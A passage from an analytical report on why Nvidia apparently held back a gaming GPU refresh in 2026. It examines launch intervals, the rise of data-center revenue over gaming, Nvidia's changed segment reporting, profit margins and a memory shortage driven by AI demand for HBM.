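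Launch dates also don't show how many cards Nvidia makes or what they cost. The price of the revived RTX 3060 rose 45% in two months, to nearly $500 at most shops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Resurrected RTX 3060 12GB price jumps 45%*. In late November, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* relayed a claim from the Board Channels forum that card makers would get 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs over three months. The forum post was only about China. If it is accurate, the cut probably matters more to buyers there than a missing refresh, but a list of launches would not show it.

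### The pace of gaming and AI designs

Over the past 25 years, Nvidia has slowed its launches of new gaming GPU generations. From the GeForce 256 in 1999 to the GeForce 8 in 2006, it launched a new generation every 7 to 17 months. The table shows the intervals since then, measured between the dates each generation's first high-end card went on sale.

| Generation | First high-end card | Months since the previous one |
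|---|---|---|
| GeForce 200 | June 2008 | 19 |
| GeForce 400 | March 2010 | 21 |
| GeForce 600 | March 2012 | 24 |
| GeForce 900 | September 2014 | 30 |
| GeForce 10 | May 2016 | 20 |
| RTX 20 | September 2018 | 28 |
| RTX 30 | September 2020 | 24 |
| RTX 40 | October 2022 | 25 |
| RTX 50 | January 2025 | 27 |
| RTX 60, if it launches in 2028 | January to December 2028 | 36 to 47 |

The last four intervals between generations average 26 months. At that pace, the RTX 60 series would have arrived around March 2027, and even the shortest interval would have put it in January 2027. So the past intervals, like the reported production schedule, suggest that the refresh is the only release missing from 2026.

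A launch in 2028 would be a much clearer break. TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) said it would end a two-year rhythm that had lasted a decade. GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028* said the gap between generations would be the longest in 20 years, but it would be the longest in Nvidia's history. Even with a January 2028 launch, the gap would be six months longer than the wait for the GeForce 900. Nvidia had also shortened that earlier wait by releasing the GTX 750 Ti, a cheaper card with the same new design, in February 2014.

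Nvidia has never confirmed a launch window for the RTX 60 cards, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* noted on 1 December that leakers disagreed on whether they would come in late 2027 or 2028. A launch in October 2027 would also mean a record wait, of 33 months.

Nvidia has been releasing new data center GPUs at a faster pace. Its Hopper GPUs reached customers in late 2022, and the first Blackwell GPUs did at the end of 2024. By August 2026, according to Nvidia, the next design, Vera Rubin, was in full production and running at companies including Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

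Nvidia releases entirely new AI chip designs about every two years, with improved versions in between, such as Blackwell Ultra in 2025. It describes this as a yearly rhythm. The Information's sources described almost the same pattern for gaming GPUs. In 2026 Nvidia kept to that schedule for AI chips but not for gaming GPUs.

Gamers may also have to wait longer for designs that AI customers already have. Nvidia's Ampere design reached data centers in May 2020 and gaming cards that September. Blackwell reached gaming cards a month or two after it reached data centers. The RTX 60 series is expected to use the Rubin design, so a January 2028 launch would come at least 17 months after AI customers started running it.

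Nvidia's faster AI releases could simply reflect a larger budget and more competition, so they don't prove that the data center business took resources from gaming. Professional cards are a closer comparison because they use the same chips and memory as gaming cards. In September 2026 Nvidia launched the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card with 21,760 cores and 84 GB of GDDR7, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (2026). It has as many cores as an RTX 5090 and 3.5 times the memory of the rumored 24 GB gaming cards.

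Nvidia was therefore able to launch a new professional card with a large amount of GDDR7 during the shortage. It probably makes far fewer of these cards than it would have made of a popular gaming refresh, so they could still use little memory in total. But the launch is hard to explain if no GDDR7 was available for new products. The price each group of customers would pay, or Nvidia's preference between them, must have played some part in the decision to launch a card for professionals rather than gamers.

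### DLSS, GeForce Now and RTX Spark

Nvidia continued to release software for gamers. In January 2026 it announced DLSS 4.5, an update that improved the picture on all RTX cards. It also raised the maximum number of extra frames that RTX 50 cards can generate for each rendered frame from three to five. A game rendered at 40 frames a second could then appear at up to 240. The extra frames make motion look smoother but don't make the game respond faster to the player.

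An update like this gives existing owners some of what they might have wanted from a new card without Nvidia having to buy any memory chips. But it is a poor replacement for the delayed refresh because software can't add memory.

Nvidia also relied on existing hardware at Gamescom, the large games fair in Cologne, in August. Its *GeForce at Gamescom 2026* (2026) advertised demonstrations of games such as *Gears of War: E-Day*, GeForce trading cards, and a chance to win RTX 50 GPUs, which had been on sale for more than a year.

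GeForce Now, Nvidia's streaming service, is another way to play without a new card. The game runs on a GPU in a data center, which sends the picture to the player over the internet. In January Nvidia announced apps for Linux PCs and Amazon's Fire TV devices. Several subscribers can use the same GPU at different times of day, so the service needs fewer GPUs than if each of them bought a card. But subscribers have to keep paying for as long as they want to play, need a good connection and don't own the hardware.

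The most serious challenge to the claim about 2026 is RTX Spark, a new chip for Windows PCs that Nvidia developed with Microsoft. It combines a main processor and a GPU in one package, which Nvidia calls a "superchip". The first devices, including Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, started at $2,599 and were due to ship from 16 October, according to *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026).

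RTX Spark is new, consumers can buy it, and it can run games because it supports Nvidia's RTX graphics technology. Nvidia rates its AI performance at one petaflop, or 1,000 trillion calculations a second, and that of the RTX 5070 Ti laptop GPU at 992 trillion. The two may be similar if both figures refer to the same kind of calculation, but AI performance is only a rough guide to how fast a chip can run a game.

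RTX Spark is evidence against 2026 being a year without a new gaming GPU if any new consumer chip that can run games counts as one. But a buyer can't put it in an existing desktop PC, and it isn't part of the GeForce range. In its August results, Nvidia presented it as a way to "reinvent the Windows PC", alongside a desktop machine for developing AI agents. The Information's claim was about chips for gaming, and it holds if that means chips Nvidia designs and sells primarily for gamers.

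Nvidia launched RTX Spark, a new consumer chip, during the memory shortage, in computers that also need memory. That weakens the broader claim that the shortage stopped Nvidia from launching anything new for consumers. Nvidia could sell the chip for AI as well as games, in machines that cost more than most graphics cards.

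## How data-center revenue overtook gaming

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, just before The Information reported the pause, Nvidia sold $16.0 billion of gaming products and $193.7 billion of data center products, out of total revenue of $215.9 billion. Ten years earlier, gaming had brought in more than half of the company's revenue and data centers about 7%.

The table shows gaming and data-center revenue from Nvidia's annual reports. The figures for the last three years are from *Segment Information*, a note in the 2026 report. The rest of Nvidia's revenue came from professional graphics, products for cars, and sales to other manufacturers.

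| Fiscal year | Gaming ($ billion) | Data center ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Gaming share | Data center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 56% | 7% |
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 57% | 20% |
| 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 53% | 25% |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 51% | 27% |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 47% | 40% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 46% | 39% |
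| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 34% | 56% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 17% | 78% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 9% | 88% |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 7% | 90% |

### CUDA and AlexNet

In November 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, its software for running general calculations on a GPU, alongside the first GeForce 8 cards. Scientists already knew that gaming cards were fast at arithmetic, but until then they had to set up each calculation as a graphics task. They stored their data as textures, wrote the calculation as a shader and read the answer back as colors.

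With CUDA, programmers could write an ordinary function in a slightly extended version of the C programming language and tell the GPU how many copies to run. To add two lists of a million numbers, a program can start a million numbered copies. Copy 5 adds the fifth pair, for example, and the GPU runs thousands of copies at a time.

Nvidia made CUDA work on its gaming cards as well as its professional ones, so students could learn it on a PC they already owned. The company earned little from this at first. Nine years after it announced CUDA, its data-center revenue was still only $0.3 billion a year.

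In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, and its result drew the technology industry's attention. Programs in the competition sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

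The researchers had trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that Nvidia launched in 2010. Each card's 3 GB of memory was too little for the whole network, which had 60 million weights, so they put half of it on each card.

Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other internet companies were soon using neural networks to recognize speech and images, and they bought GPUs for their data centers. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 5.7-fold in the two years from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2018, while its gaming revenue took ten years to grow by the same factor.

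### Chips designed for AI first

AlexNet ran on hardware that Nvidia had designed for games. In 2017 Nvidia announced the V100, a data center GPU with the first tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming cards now have them too. In each clock cycle, a V100 tensor core multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third. This takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the product's 16 entries.

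The V100 has 640 tensor cores, each of which does 64 multiplications per cycle, for a total of 40,960. Its 5,120 ordinary cores do one each. The new tensor cores therefore made the chip about eight times as fast at matrix multiplication, provided the inputs were stored at 16 bits instead of 32.

Nvidia never released a GeForce line based on Volta, the V100's design. Gamers first got tensor cores in September 2018, with the RTX 20 series. By then, Nvidia was developing its AI circuits for data centers first and adapting them for games afterward.

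At the end of 2017, Nvidia also changed the license for its GeForce software to forbid most uses in data centers, which made it harder for companies to fill their servers with cheaper gaming cards.

Data center revenue rose unevenly. In fiscal 2020, when large cloud companies had cut back their purchases, it grew by only 2%. Gaming revenue fell by 12% that year, but data centers still brought in little more than half as much as gaming.

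### The two crossings

Nvidia's data-center revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2020. It would not have done so without revenue from Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. Nvidia completed its purchase of Mellanox for about $7 billion on 27 April 2020, the first day of that quarter.

Nvidia wanted a networking company because large neural networks need many GPUs. In a common training method, each GPU works through different examples and calculates how every weight should change. The GPUs then have to average their results before any can start the next step. If the neural network has a billion weights and stores each at 16 bits, every GPU has 2 GB of changes to share at every step. If the connection between the GPUs is slow, this expensive hardware sits idle much of the time.

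| Quarter ended | Gaming ($ billion) | Data center ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 1.34 | 1.14 |
| July 2020 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| October 2020 | 2.27 | 1.90 |
| January 2022 | 3.42 | 3.26 |
| 1 May 2022 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| July 2022 | 2.04 | 3.81 |

Nvidia said about 14% of its $3.87 billion revenue in the July 2020 quarter, or roughly $540 million, came from Mellanox. Without Mellanox, data-center revenue would have been about $1.2 billion, and gaming would have stayed ahead.

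Gaming led again in the next quarter and kept its lead until January 2022. Nvidia had released the RTX 30 series, people were spending more time at home during the pandemic, and cryptocurrency miners were also buying gaming cards. Data-center revenue passed gaming revenue in the quarter that ended on 1 May 2022 and has stayed ahead since.

Nvidia's data-center revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue for a full year in fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023. Data-center revenue rose by 41% to $15.0 billion, while gaming revenue fell by 27% to $9.1 billion. Data centers would have led even if gaming had matched its record revenue from the year before.

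OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months before the end of that fiscal year. Nvidia's data center revenue fell from $3.8 billion to $3.6 billion in that year's last quarter. So data centers had overtaken gaming before the chatbot boom began, thanks to cloud computing, earlier kinds of AI and the Mellanox purchase.

### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT's success set off a race to build larger language models and the data centers to run them. In the quarter that ended in January 2024, Nvidia's data center revenue was $18.4 billion, five times as much as a year earlier. Gaming revenue also recovered, rising 56% to $2.9 billion.

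Companies need GPUs both to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. On Nvidia's May 2026 earnings call, Kress described a shift from models that answer in one pass to models that reason before answering, and then to agents. Each shift usually requires more computation per request, so demand for GPUs can grow even if the number of users does not.

Nvidia sold little networking equipment before it bought Mellanox, but its networking business later became larger than its gaming business. Networking revenue was $13.0 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $11.4 billion for gaming. In fiscal 2026 it rose to $31.4 billion, almost twice gaming revenue. It was $14.8 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 alone, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2026).

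### A smaller share of a much larger company

Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 56% in fiscal 2016 to 7% in fiscal 2026, but gaming revenue rose from $2.8 billion to $16.0 billion. The fiscal 2026 figure was a record for gaming and nearly matched the whole company's revenue in fiscal 2021.

The same thing happened over a shorter period. Between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2026, gaming revenue grew 1.29-fold and total revenue 8.02-fold. Gaming's share therefore shrank to 1.29 ÷ 8.02, or 16%, of what it had been:

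46.3% × 0.16 ≈ 7.4%

Data centers accounted for 97% of the increase in Nvidia's revenue over those four years, and gaming for 2%. US consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth in the same period, so gaming revenue grew by less than 10% after inflation. Gaming revenue grew by 77% before inflation if measured from the slump of fiscal 2023 instead, so claims about how well gaming has done depend on the starting year.

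Nvidia's quarterly results confirm The Information's figures for gaming's share of revenue, which fell from 34.6% in the nine months to October 2022 to 8.3% in the same period of 2025. But a falling share is poor evidence that Nvidia was neglecting gamers. In fiscal 2026, when Nvidia launched the RTX 50 series, gaming revenue rose by 41%, yet its share still fell from 8.7% to 7.4% because data-center revenue grew by 68%.

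Nvidia now has much less at stake in gaming. Halving gaming revenue would have cut the company's total revenue by 28% in fiscal 2016, but by less than 4% in fiscal 2026. Shareholders might now hardly notice a missing GPU refresh, which would have been a serious problem for them ten years ago.

Still, $16.0 billion is a lot for any company to put at risk. The accounts make it plausible that Nvidia's managers would put AI customers first in a shortage, but they aren't evidence that Nvidia wanted to leave gaming.

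Nvidia's gaming revenue also includes chips for game consoles, such as the Switch 2, which Nintendo launched in June 2025. Some of the growth in fiscal 2026 may therefore have come from console chips rather than RTX 50 graphics cards.

### The end of separate gaming figures

Nvidia last published a gaming revenue figure for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists gaming revenue of $3,727 million, up 47% from a year earlier but down 13% from the previous quarter. From the next quarter on, Nvidia reported revenue under only two categories, Data Center and Edge Computing.

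Nvidia has published revenue under both its old and new categories for eight quarters. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* shows that in those quarters, the new Edge Computing category equals the sum of four old ones: gaming, professional visualization (mainly graphics for workstations), automotive, and "OEM and other" (various sales to other manufacturers). Outsiders can therefore trace the combined total back for years, but they can't split the new figures into the old categories.

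| Quarter ended | Edge Computing ($ billion) | Gaming ($ billion) | Gaming's share of Edge Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 74% |
| January 2026 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 64% |
| April 2026 | 6.4 | Not published | Unknown |
| July 2026 | 7.2 | Not published | Unknown |
| October 2026 | 8.2 | Not published | Unknown |

Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue rose 42% from a year earlier to $8.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, about 13 times as much. Edge Computing's share of Nvidia's revenue still fell from 10% to 7% over the year.

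Gaming revenue could have risen or fallen over the year even though Edge Computing revenue grew 42%. It rose only if gaming still made up more than 52% of Edge Computing. At 74%, its share in October 2025, gaming revenue would have been about $6.1 billion, up 42%. At 64%, its share in January 2026, it would have been about $5.2 billion, up 23%. At 45%, it would have been $3.7 billion, down 13%.

Gaming's share of Edge Computing revenue could be below 52% because the rest of the category has been growing much faster. Between October 2025 and January 2026, total Edge Computing revenue hardly changed, but professional visualization rose 74% and gaming fell 13%. Two more quarters of strong workstation sales could have pushed gaming's share well below 64%.

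Slower consumer PC sales in the July 2026 quarter, confirmed in Nvidia's quarterly filing, suggest that this was happening. If gaming revenue did not exceed the $4.3 billion of a year earlier, the other products must have brought in at least $2.9 billion, more than double their earlier $1.4 billion. That increase is large but not implausible, since professional visualization had grown by 159% in the year to January.

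Some of the $8.2 billion October figure may have come from Nvidia's RTX Spark chip rather than GeForce, because Nvidia counts PCs in Edge Computing. The first computers with the chip were due to ship nine days before the quarter ended, and PC makers need chips well before they can ship finished machines.

On the May call, Kress said that physical AI had brought in more than $9 billion over the previous 12 months. That figure must include a lot of data center equipment, such as the computers on which carmakers train their driving software, because all the non-gaming categories now in Edge Computing, including workstations, brought in only $6.2 billion in fiscal 2026. Subtracting the $9 billion from Edge Computing revenue would therefore give a gaming figure that is far too low.

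### Why Nvidia changed the categories

Nvidia said in its filing that the new categories better reflect its "current and future growth drivers". On the May call, Huang divided the business into the largest cloud companies, the many other organizations that build AI data centers, and what he called the "robotic edge". In the same answer, which did not mention gaming, he said computing had largely been about personal computers and would in future be about "personal AI".

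This explanation is plausible. By fiscal 2026, gaming brought in only 7% of revenue, and professional visualization and automotive brought in less than 2% each. The new categories also give investors more detail about the customers who account for most of Nvidia's sales, which helps them judge how much the company depends on a few buyers. In the October 2026 quarter, the large cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of data center products, and all other customers bought $47.5 billion.

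A more skeptical reading is that the change hid a weak gaming business. edgar.tools, a website that republishes company filings, warns investors that companies in general often merge segments when they change strategy or try to hide declining performance. The timing fits that reading, since Nvidia stopped reporting a gaming figure one quarter after gaming revenue had fallen by 13%, just as Kress began to report weaker consumer demand.

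Nvidia also didn't report gaming revenue in its May results, which would have settled the matter. It did report data center revenue "under the previous sub-markets", with $60.4 billion for computing and $14.8 billion for networking, so that investors could compare the quarter with earlier ones. Nvidia must have been able to calculate a gaming figure too, since it had published one three months earlier.

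But under the new system, Nvidia also stopped regularly reporting networking revenue, which had just tripled in a year. A company that only wanted to hide bad news would have had no reason to do that. Nvidia most likely redesigned its accounts around AI customers and did not think gaming was important enough to report separately. It may have welcomed hiding a decline, but nothing it has published shows that this was its aim.

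Nvidia's press releases have also shifted away from gaming. In May, the company listed DLSS first among its Edge Computing products. The August release lists nine developments under that heading, including robotaxis, a humanoid robot and computers for AI developers, and none of them mentions GeForce or a game.

### What the Graphics segment still shows

Nvidia still publishes some figures related to gaming. US accounting rules require companies to report their segments as their top decision maker reviews them, and one of Nvidia's two segments is still Graphics. According to its filing for the July 2026 quarter, Graphics had revenue of $7.9 billion, up 46% from a year earlier, and operating income of $3.9 billion. The other segment, Compute & Networking, had revenue of $88.3 billion.

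Graphics covers GeForce GPUs and the professional RTX cards used in workstations. It excludes the cars and robots that make Edge Computing hard to interpret, but it still combines gaming and workstation revenue, and workstations were the part that was growing. Nvidia attributes the increase in Graphics revenue to its Blackwell design, which both kinds of card use.

The Graphics segment apparently also includes some data center sales. Its revenue in the July quarter was $0.7 billion higher than Edge Computing revenue, even though Edge Computing includes products for cars and Graphics does not. The difference must come from products that Nvidia counts as Data Center when it sorts revenue by market. Professional graphics cards for servers are the most likely source, since Nvidia listed a new one, the RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition, among its data center products in May.

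People often confuse Nvidia's gaming revenue with the revenue of its Graphics segment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report* gives gaming GPUs only 11.45% of revenue in its headline, but gives the same figure for Graphics in the line below. Nvidia's annual report puts gaming at 7.4% of fiscal 2026 revenue and Graphics at 10.4%.

### Profit margins in the two segments

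The segment figures also show how much Nvidia keeps from each dollar of sales. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue, so for Graphics in fiscal 2026 it was:

$9,156 million ÷ $22,459 million = 40.8%

| Period | Compute & Networking | Graphics | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 67.5% | 43.2% | 24.3 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 71.3% | 35.5% | 35.8 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 67.3% | 40.8% | 26.5 |
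| April 2026 quarter | 71.5% | 41.6% | 29.9 |
| July 2026 quarter | 71.0% | 49.2% | 21.8 |

In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's margin was about 67% in Compute & Networking and 41% in Graphics, close to the margins The Information reported. The Compute & Networking margin would have been 69.6% without a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China but could no longer sell there after the US tightened its export rules.

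Nvidia therefore had a financial reason to favor AI products when both businesses needed the same parts. But Graphics was also very profitable. Its operating income rose by 57% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, to $9.2 billion, and its margin reached 49% in the July 2026 quarter, in the middle of the pause. Richer professional customers may explain much of that improvement, so Nvidia wasn't necessarily earning more from each gaming card.

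An average margin can also understate what Nvidia gains by selling more, because many costs, such as chip designers' salaries, do not rise with every card sold. In the July 2026 quarter, Graphics revenue rose by $2.5 billion from a year earlier and operating income by $1.7 billion, so Nvidia kept about 66 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. In Compute & Networking it kept 73 cents, only seven cents more.

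The margins depend partly on how Nvidia chooses to divide development costs between the segments, because its gaming and AI chips share designs and software. If it charged more of those costs to Compute & Networking, Graphics would look more profitable. Neither segment's margin accounts for stock compensation or some central costs, which together came to $8.9 billion in fiscal 2026.

Nvidia no longer publishes gaming revenue, and it publishes a gross margin only for the whole company (75.0% in the July 2026 quarter), so figures for gaming alone are estimates. S&P Global (2026) put gaming's gross margin that quarter at 58.46%, about 1.5 percentage points above analysts' expectations, though such an estimate can't be accurate to two decimal places. Gross margin does not subtract the cost of research and running the company, so comparing it with the 71% operating margin in Compute & Networking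 would make gaming look more profitable than it is.

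## Why a memory shortage led Nvidia to hold back gaming cards

The AI boom can cause a shortage of GDDR7 even though Nvidia's largest AI systems don't use it. When memory makers use more silicon wafers for AI customers, they have fewer left to make memory for graphics cards.

### From AI servers to graphics memory

Nvidia's newest AI system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM, for a total of about 20,700 GB. Together, the main processors have up to 54,000 GB of ordinary low-power DRAM, enough for 3,375 PCs with 16 GB each. AI data centers therefore compete with PC and phone makers for standard memory.

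HBM also takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as DDR5, according to Micron. The stacked chips need room for thousands of vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only 0.99¹², or about 89%, of the stacks work. At three to one, the HBM in a Vera Rubin rack uses the capacity needed to make about 62,000 GB of DDR5. Adding the processors' memory brings the total to about 116,000 GB, more than the combined memory of 7,000 RTX 5080s.

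Suppose the world's factories could make 100 units of ordinary DRAM but use 10% of their capacity for HBM, which leaves 90 units. If they move another 10% of their total capacity to HBM, they gain just over 3 units of HBM, and the supply of ordinary DRAM falls to 80 units, or by 11%. AI customers also want more of those 80 units for their processors, so the supply for PCs, phones and graphics cards falls by more than 11%.

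GDDR7 becomes scarce too. If a wafer of server memory earns more than a wafer of GDDR7, memory makers produce less GDDR7 until graphics card companies offer more for it. HBM has to sell for at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to make up for the extra silicon it uses, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking. A shortage of one kind of DRAM therefore tends to raise the price of the others.

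Memory makers also had reason to be cautious about building new factories, because they had lost billions of dollars in 2023 when they had more memory than they could sell.

Demand kept growing. On the August call, Nvidia said the five largest cloud companies would spend nearly $800 billion on capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. It also announced that Amazon's cloud business would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. If they were all Vera Rubin GPUs, making their HBM alone would take as much factory capacity as making the memory for 108 million RTX 5080s.

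### Memory prices in 2026

Nvidia and its suppliers keep their contract prices private. Nvidia's profit margins give some idea of how its memory costs changed, and leaks from the supply chain give a rougher idea of GDDR7 prices.

In November 2025, a few weeks before its managers reportedly delayed the refresh, Nvidia aimed to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s percent range the following year, according to *NVIDIA Corp*, Alpha Spread's summary of that month's earnings call. By August 2026, it expected a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, and 72% to 73% for the following fiscal year, once its own price increases took effect.

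At a 75% margin, Nvidia spends 25 cents to make each dollar's worth of products. At 71.5%, it spends 28.5 cents, or 14% more. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion in the January quarter. On that revenue, the extra 3.5 cents per dollar would add about $4.6 billion in costs over three months.

The decline had barely started by October. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter, above its forecast of 74%. This may be partly because it was still selling products made with cheaper memory. At the end of July it had $31.6 billion of inventory, enough for about four months of sales at that quarter's costs, so higher memory prices take a while to show up in its accounts.

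AI customers are paying for some of the increase. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reported that customers had been told to expect AI server price increases of more than 15% in some cases because of memory costs. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25 to make. If the price rises to $115 and the margin falls from 75% to 72.5%, the cost has risen by about 27%, to about $31.60. Gross profit still rises, from $75 to about $83.40. Nvidia can therefore earn more on each system while its margin falls, so a lower margin doesn't necessarily make AI products less attractive to the company.

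The evidence on GDDR7 is more limited. Morales relayed a July price for 3 GB chips that was two to three times that of 2 GB chips, or 1.3 to 2 times as much per gigabyte. Lilly reported in November that a 24 GB RTX 5080 had been canceled, which suggests that GDDR7 was still too expensive for a refresh. Neither report gave a price in dollars.

Some companies couldn't get enough memory. In February, TrendForce cited a Reuters report that customers of the phone chip maker Qualcomm were struggling to find enough to finish their products. Nvidia might therefore have had trouble supplying a refresh even if it was willing to pay the market price.

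### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia has responded to the shortage by promising to buy far more from its suppliers. Its supply commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a copy of its results published by Boardroom Alpha. They were up 63% from the previous quarter, according to Alpha Spread, which puts the July figure at about $31 billion.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments ($ billion) |
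|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 31 |
| October 2025 | 50 |
| April 2026 | 119 |
| July 2026 | 279 |
| October 2026 | 390 |

NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* confirms the rise from $119 billion to $279 billion and attributes it "primarily" to memory. In *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, 정 (2026) linked the rise to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The October figure comes from Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, which put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

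According to the July schedule, Nvidia had to pay $92 billion in the second half of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that. If Nvidia's forecasts hold, the products it sells in that half-year will cost about $66 billion to make, so it had promised to buy considerably more than those sales require. It can use the rest to support the following year's growth.

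These contracts protect Nvidia from the shortage, but they can make it worse for companies that buy memory as they need it. A memory maker that has promised much of its output to Nvidia has less to offer a laptop company.

Nvidia's purchase commitments don't necessarily show how much more memory it will get, because if memory prices double, so does the cost of buying the same number of chips. Nvidia also doesn't say how much of the money is for HBM, ordinary DRAM or GDDR7, so some of it may go toward memory for gaming cards.

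That share is probably small. The $160 billion increase in the July quarter was about as much as the Graphics segment, which includes workstation cards, would bring in over five years at its current rate. Kress described the supply commitments as essential for Vera Rubin and did not mention GeForce. The commitments are good evidence of Nvidia's priorities in the summer of 2026, but Nvidia made most of them after the reported December decision, so they can't show what its managers were thinking then.

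### Profit per gigabyte

A company that can't get enough of some part earns the most by using it where each unit brings in the most profit. Once it has supplied all the customers for its most profitable product, it moves on to the next. For memory, the calculation is:

value per GB = (price − cost of all other parts) ÷ GB of memory

This leaves out the cost of the memory because, if every gigabyte costs the same, the cost doesn't change which product is the best use of the memory.

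The RTX 5090 and the professional RTX PRO 6000 make a good comparison because they use the same chip design and type of memory. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and the RTX PRO 6000 sold for about $8,500 around its launch in 2025. Nvidia doesn't publish the cost of the chip, board and cooler, so the table's figure of $700 per card is an assumption.

| Card | Price | Left after other parts | Memory | Value per GB |
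|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $1,299 | 32 GB | $41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $8,500 | $7,800 | 96 GB | $81 |

With these figures, the professional card earns twice as much per gigabyte. It would still earn 1.4 times as much if the other parts cost nothing, and more than twice as much if they cost more than the estimated $700.

The comparison depends much more on the price of the gaming card. The RTX 5090 would match the professional card at about $3,300, if Nvidia received the whole increase and the professional card's price stayed the same. But the companies that build and sell gaming cards take a share of the price, so the table somewhat overstates how profitable the RTX 5090 is for Nvidia.

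The two cards also use different GDDR7 chips. The RTX 5090 has sixteen 2 GB chips, while the RTX PRO 6000 has thirty-two 3 GB chips. If a 2 GB chip costs $20 and a 3 GB chip costs two to three times as much, the memory costs $320 for the gaming card and $1,280 to $1,920 for the professional one. Even after paying for it, Nvidia would have about twice as much left per GB from the RTX PRO 6000 ($61 to $68) as from the RTX 5090 ($31).

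Nvidia still has reason to make gaming cards, because far fewer people will pay $8,500 for a graphics card than $1,999, and it gains nothing from professional cards it can't sell. It would use its memory to meet demand for professional cards first, then put the rest into gaming cards.

### The comparison with HBM

The calculation is harder for a system with HBM. NVIDIA estimates its revenue from Vera Rubin at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity. Its planned site in Ohio would use 4.25 gigawatts and hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At that rate, the site would bring in about $170 billion, or $113,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the processors and networking equipment.

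Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is about 75%, so the AI system costs it about $28,000 per GPU to make, including memory. Subtracting the cost of the other parts, which must be between $0 and $28,000, from the system's price per GPU leaves $85,000 to $113,000, or $295 to $394 for each of the 288 GB of HBM. An RTX 5090 earns $41 per GB, so the AI system seems to earn seven to ten times as much per gigabyte of memory.

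But counting all the factory capacity the AI system needs removes most of that advantage. At a three-to-one ratio, 288 GB of HBM uses the capacity for 864 GB of DDR5. The GPU's share of the processors' memory adds up to 750 GB, for a total of 1,614 GB. The AI system then earns $53 to $70 per GB of DDR5 capacity, which is 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as the gaming card but less than the professional card.

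These results are rough because the ratio refers to DDR5. GDDR7 chips need extra circuits for their high speed, so a gigabyte of GDDR7 probably takes up more silicon than a gigabyte of DDR5. That would make the AI system look better. HBM4 takes up more silicon per gigabyte than earlier HBM, which would make the AI system look worse. The AI system seems to be the better use of scarce capacity, but by much less than the prices of the two products suggest.

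Only the memory makers, not Nvidia, can switch production from GDDR7 to HBM, and they have to decide months before the chips are ready.

AI systems are almost as sensitive to memory prices as gaming cards. Suppose the price of ordinary DRAM and GDDR7 rises by $10 per GB, and that of HBM by $30 because it uses more silicon per GB. An RTX 5080 would then cost $160 more to make, which is 16% of its $999 launch price. A Vera Rubin system would cost about $16,000 more per GPU, which is 14% of its price per GPU.

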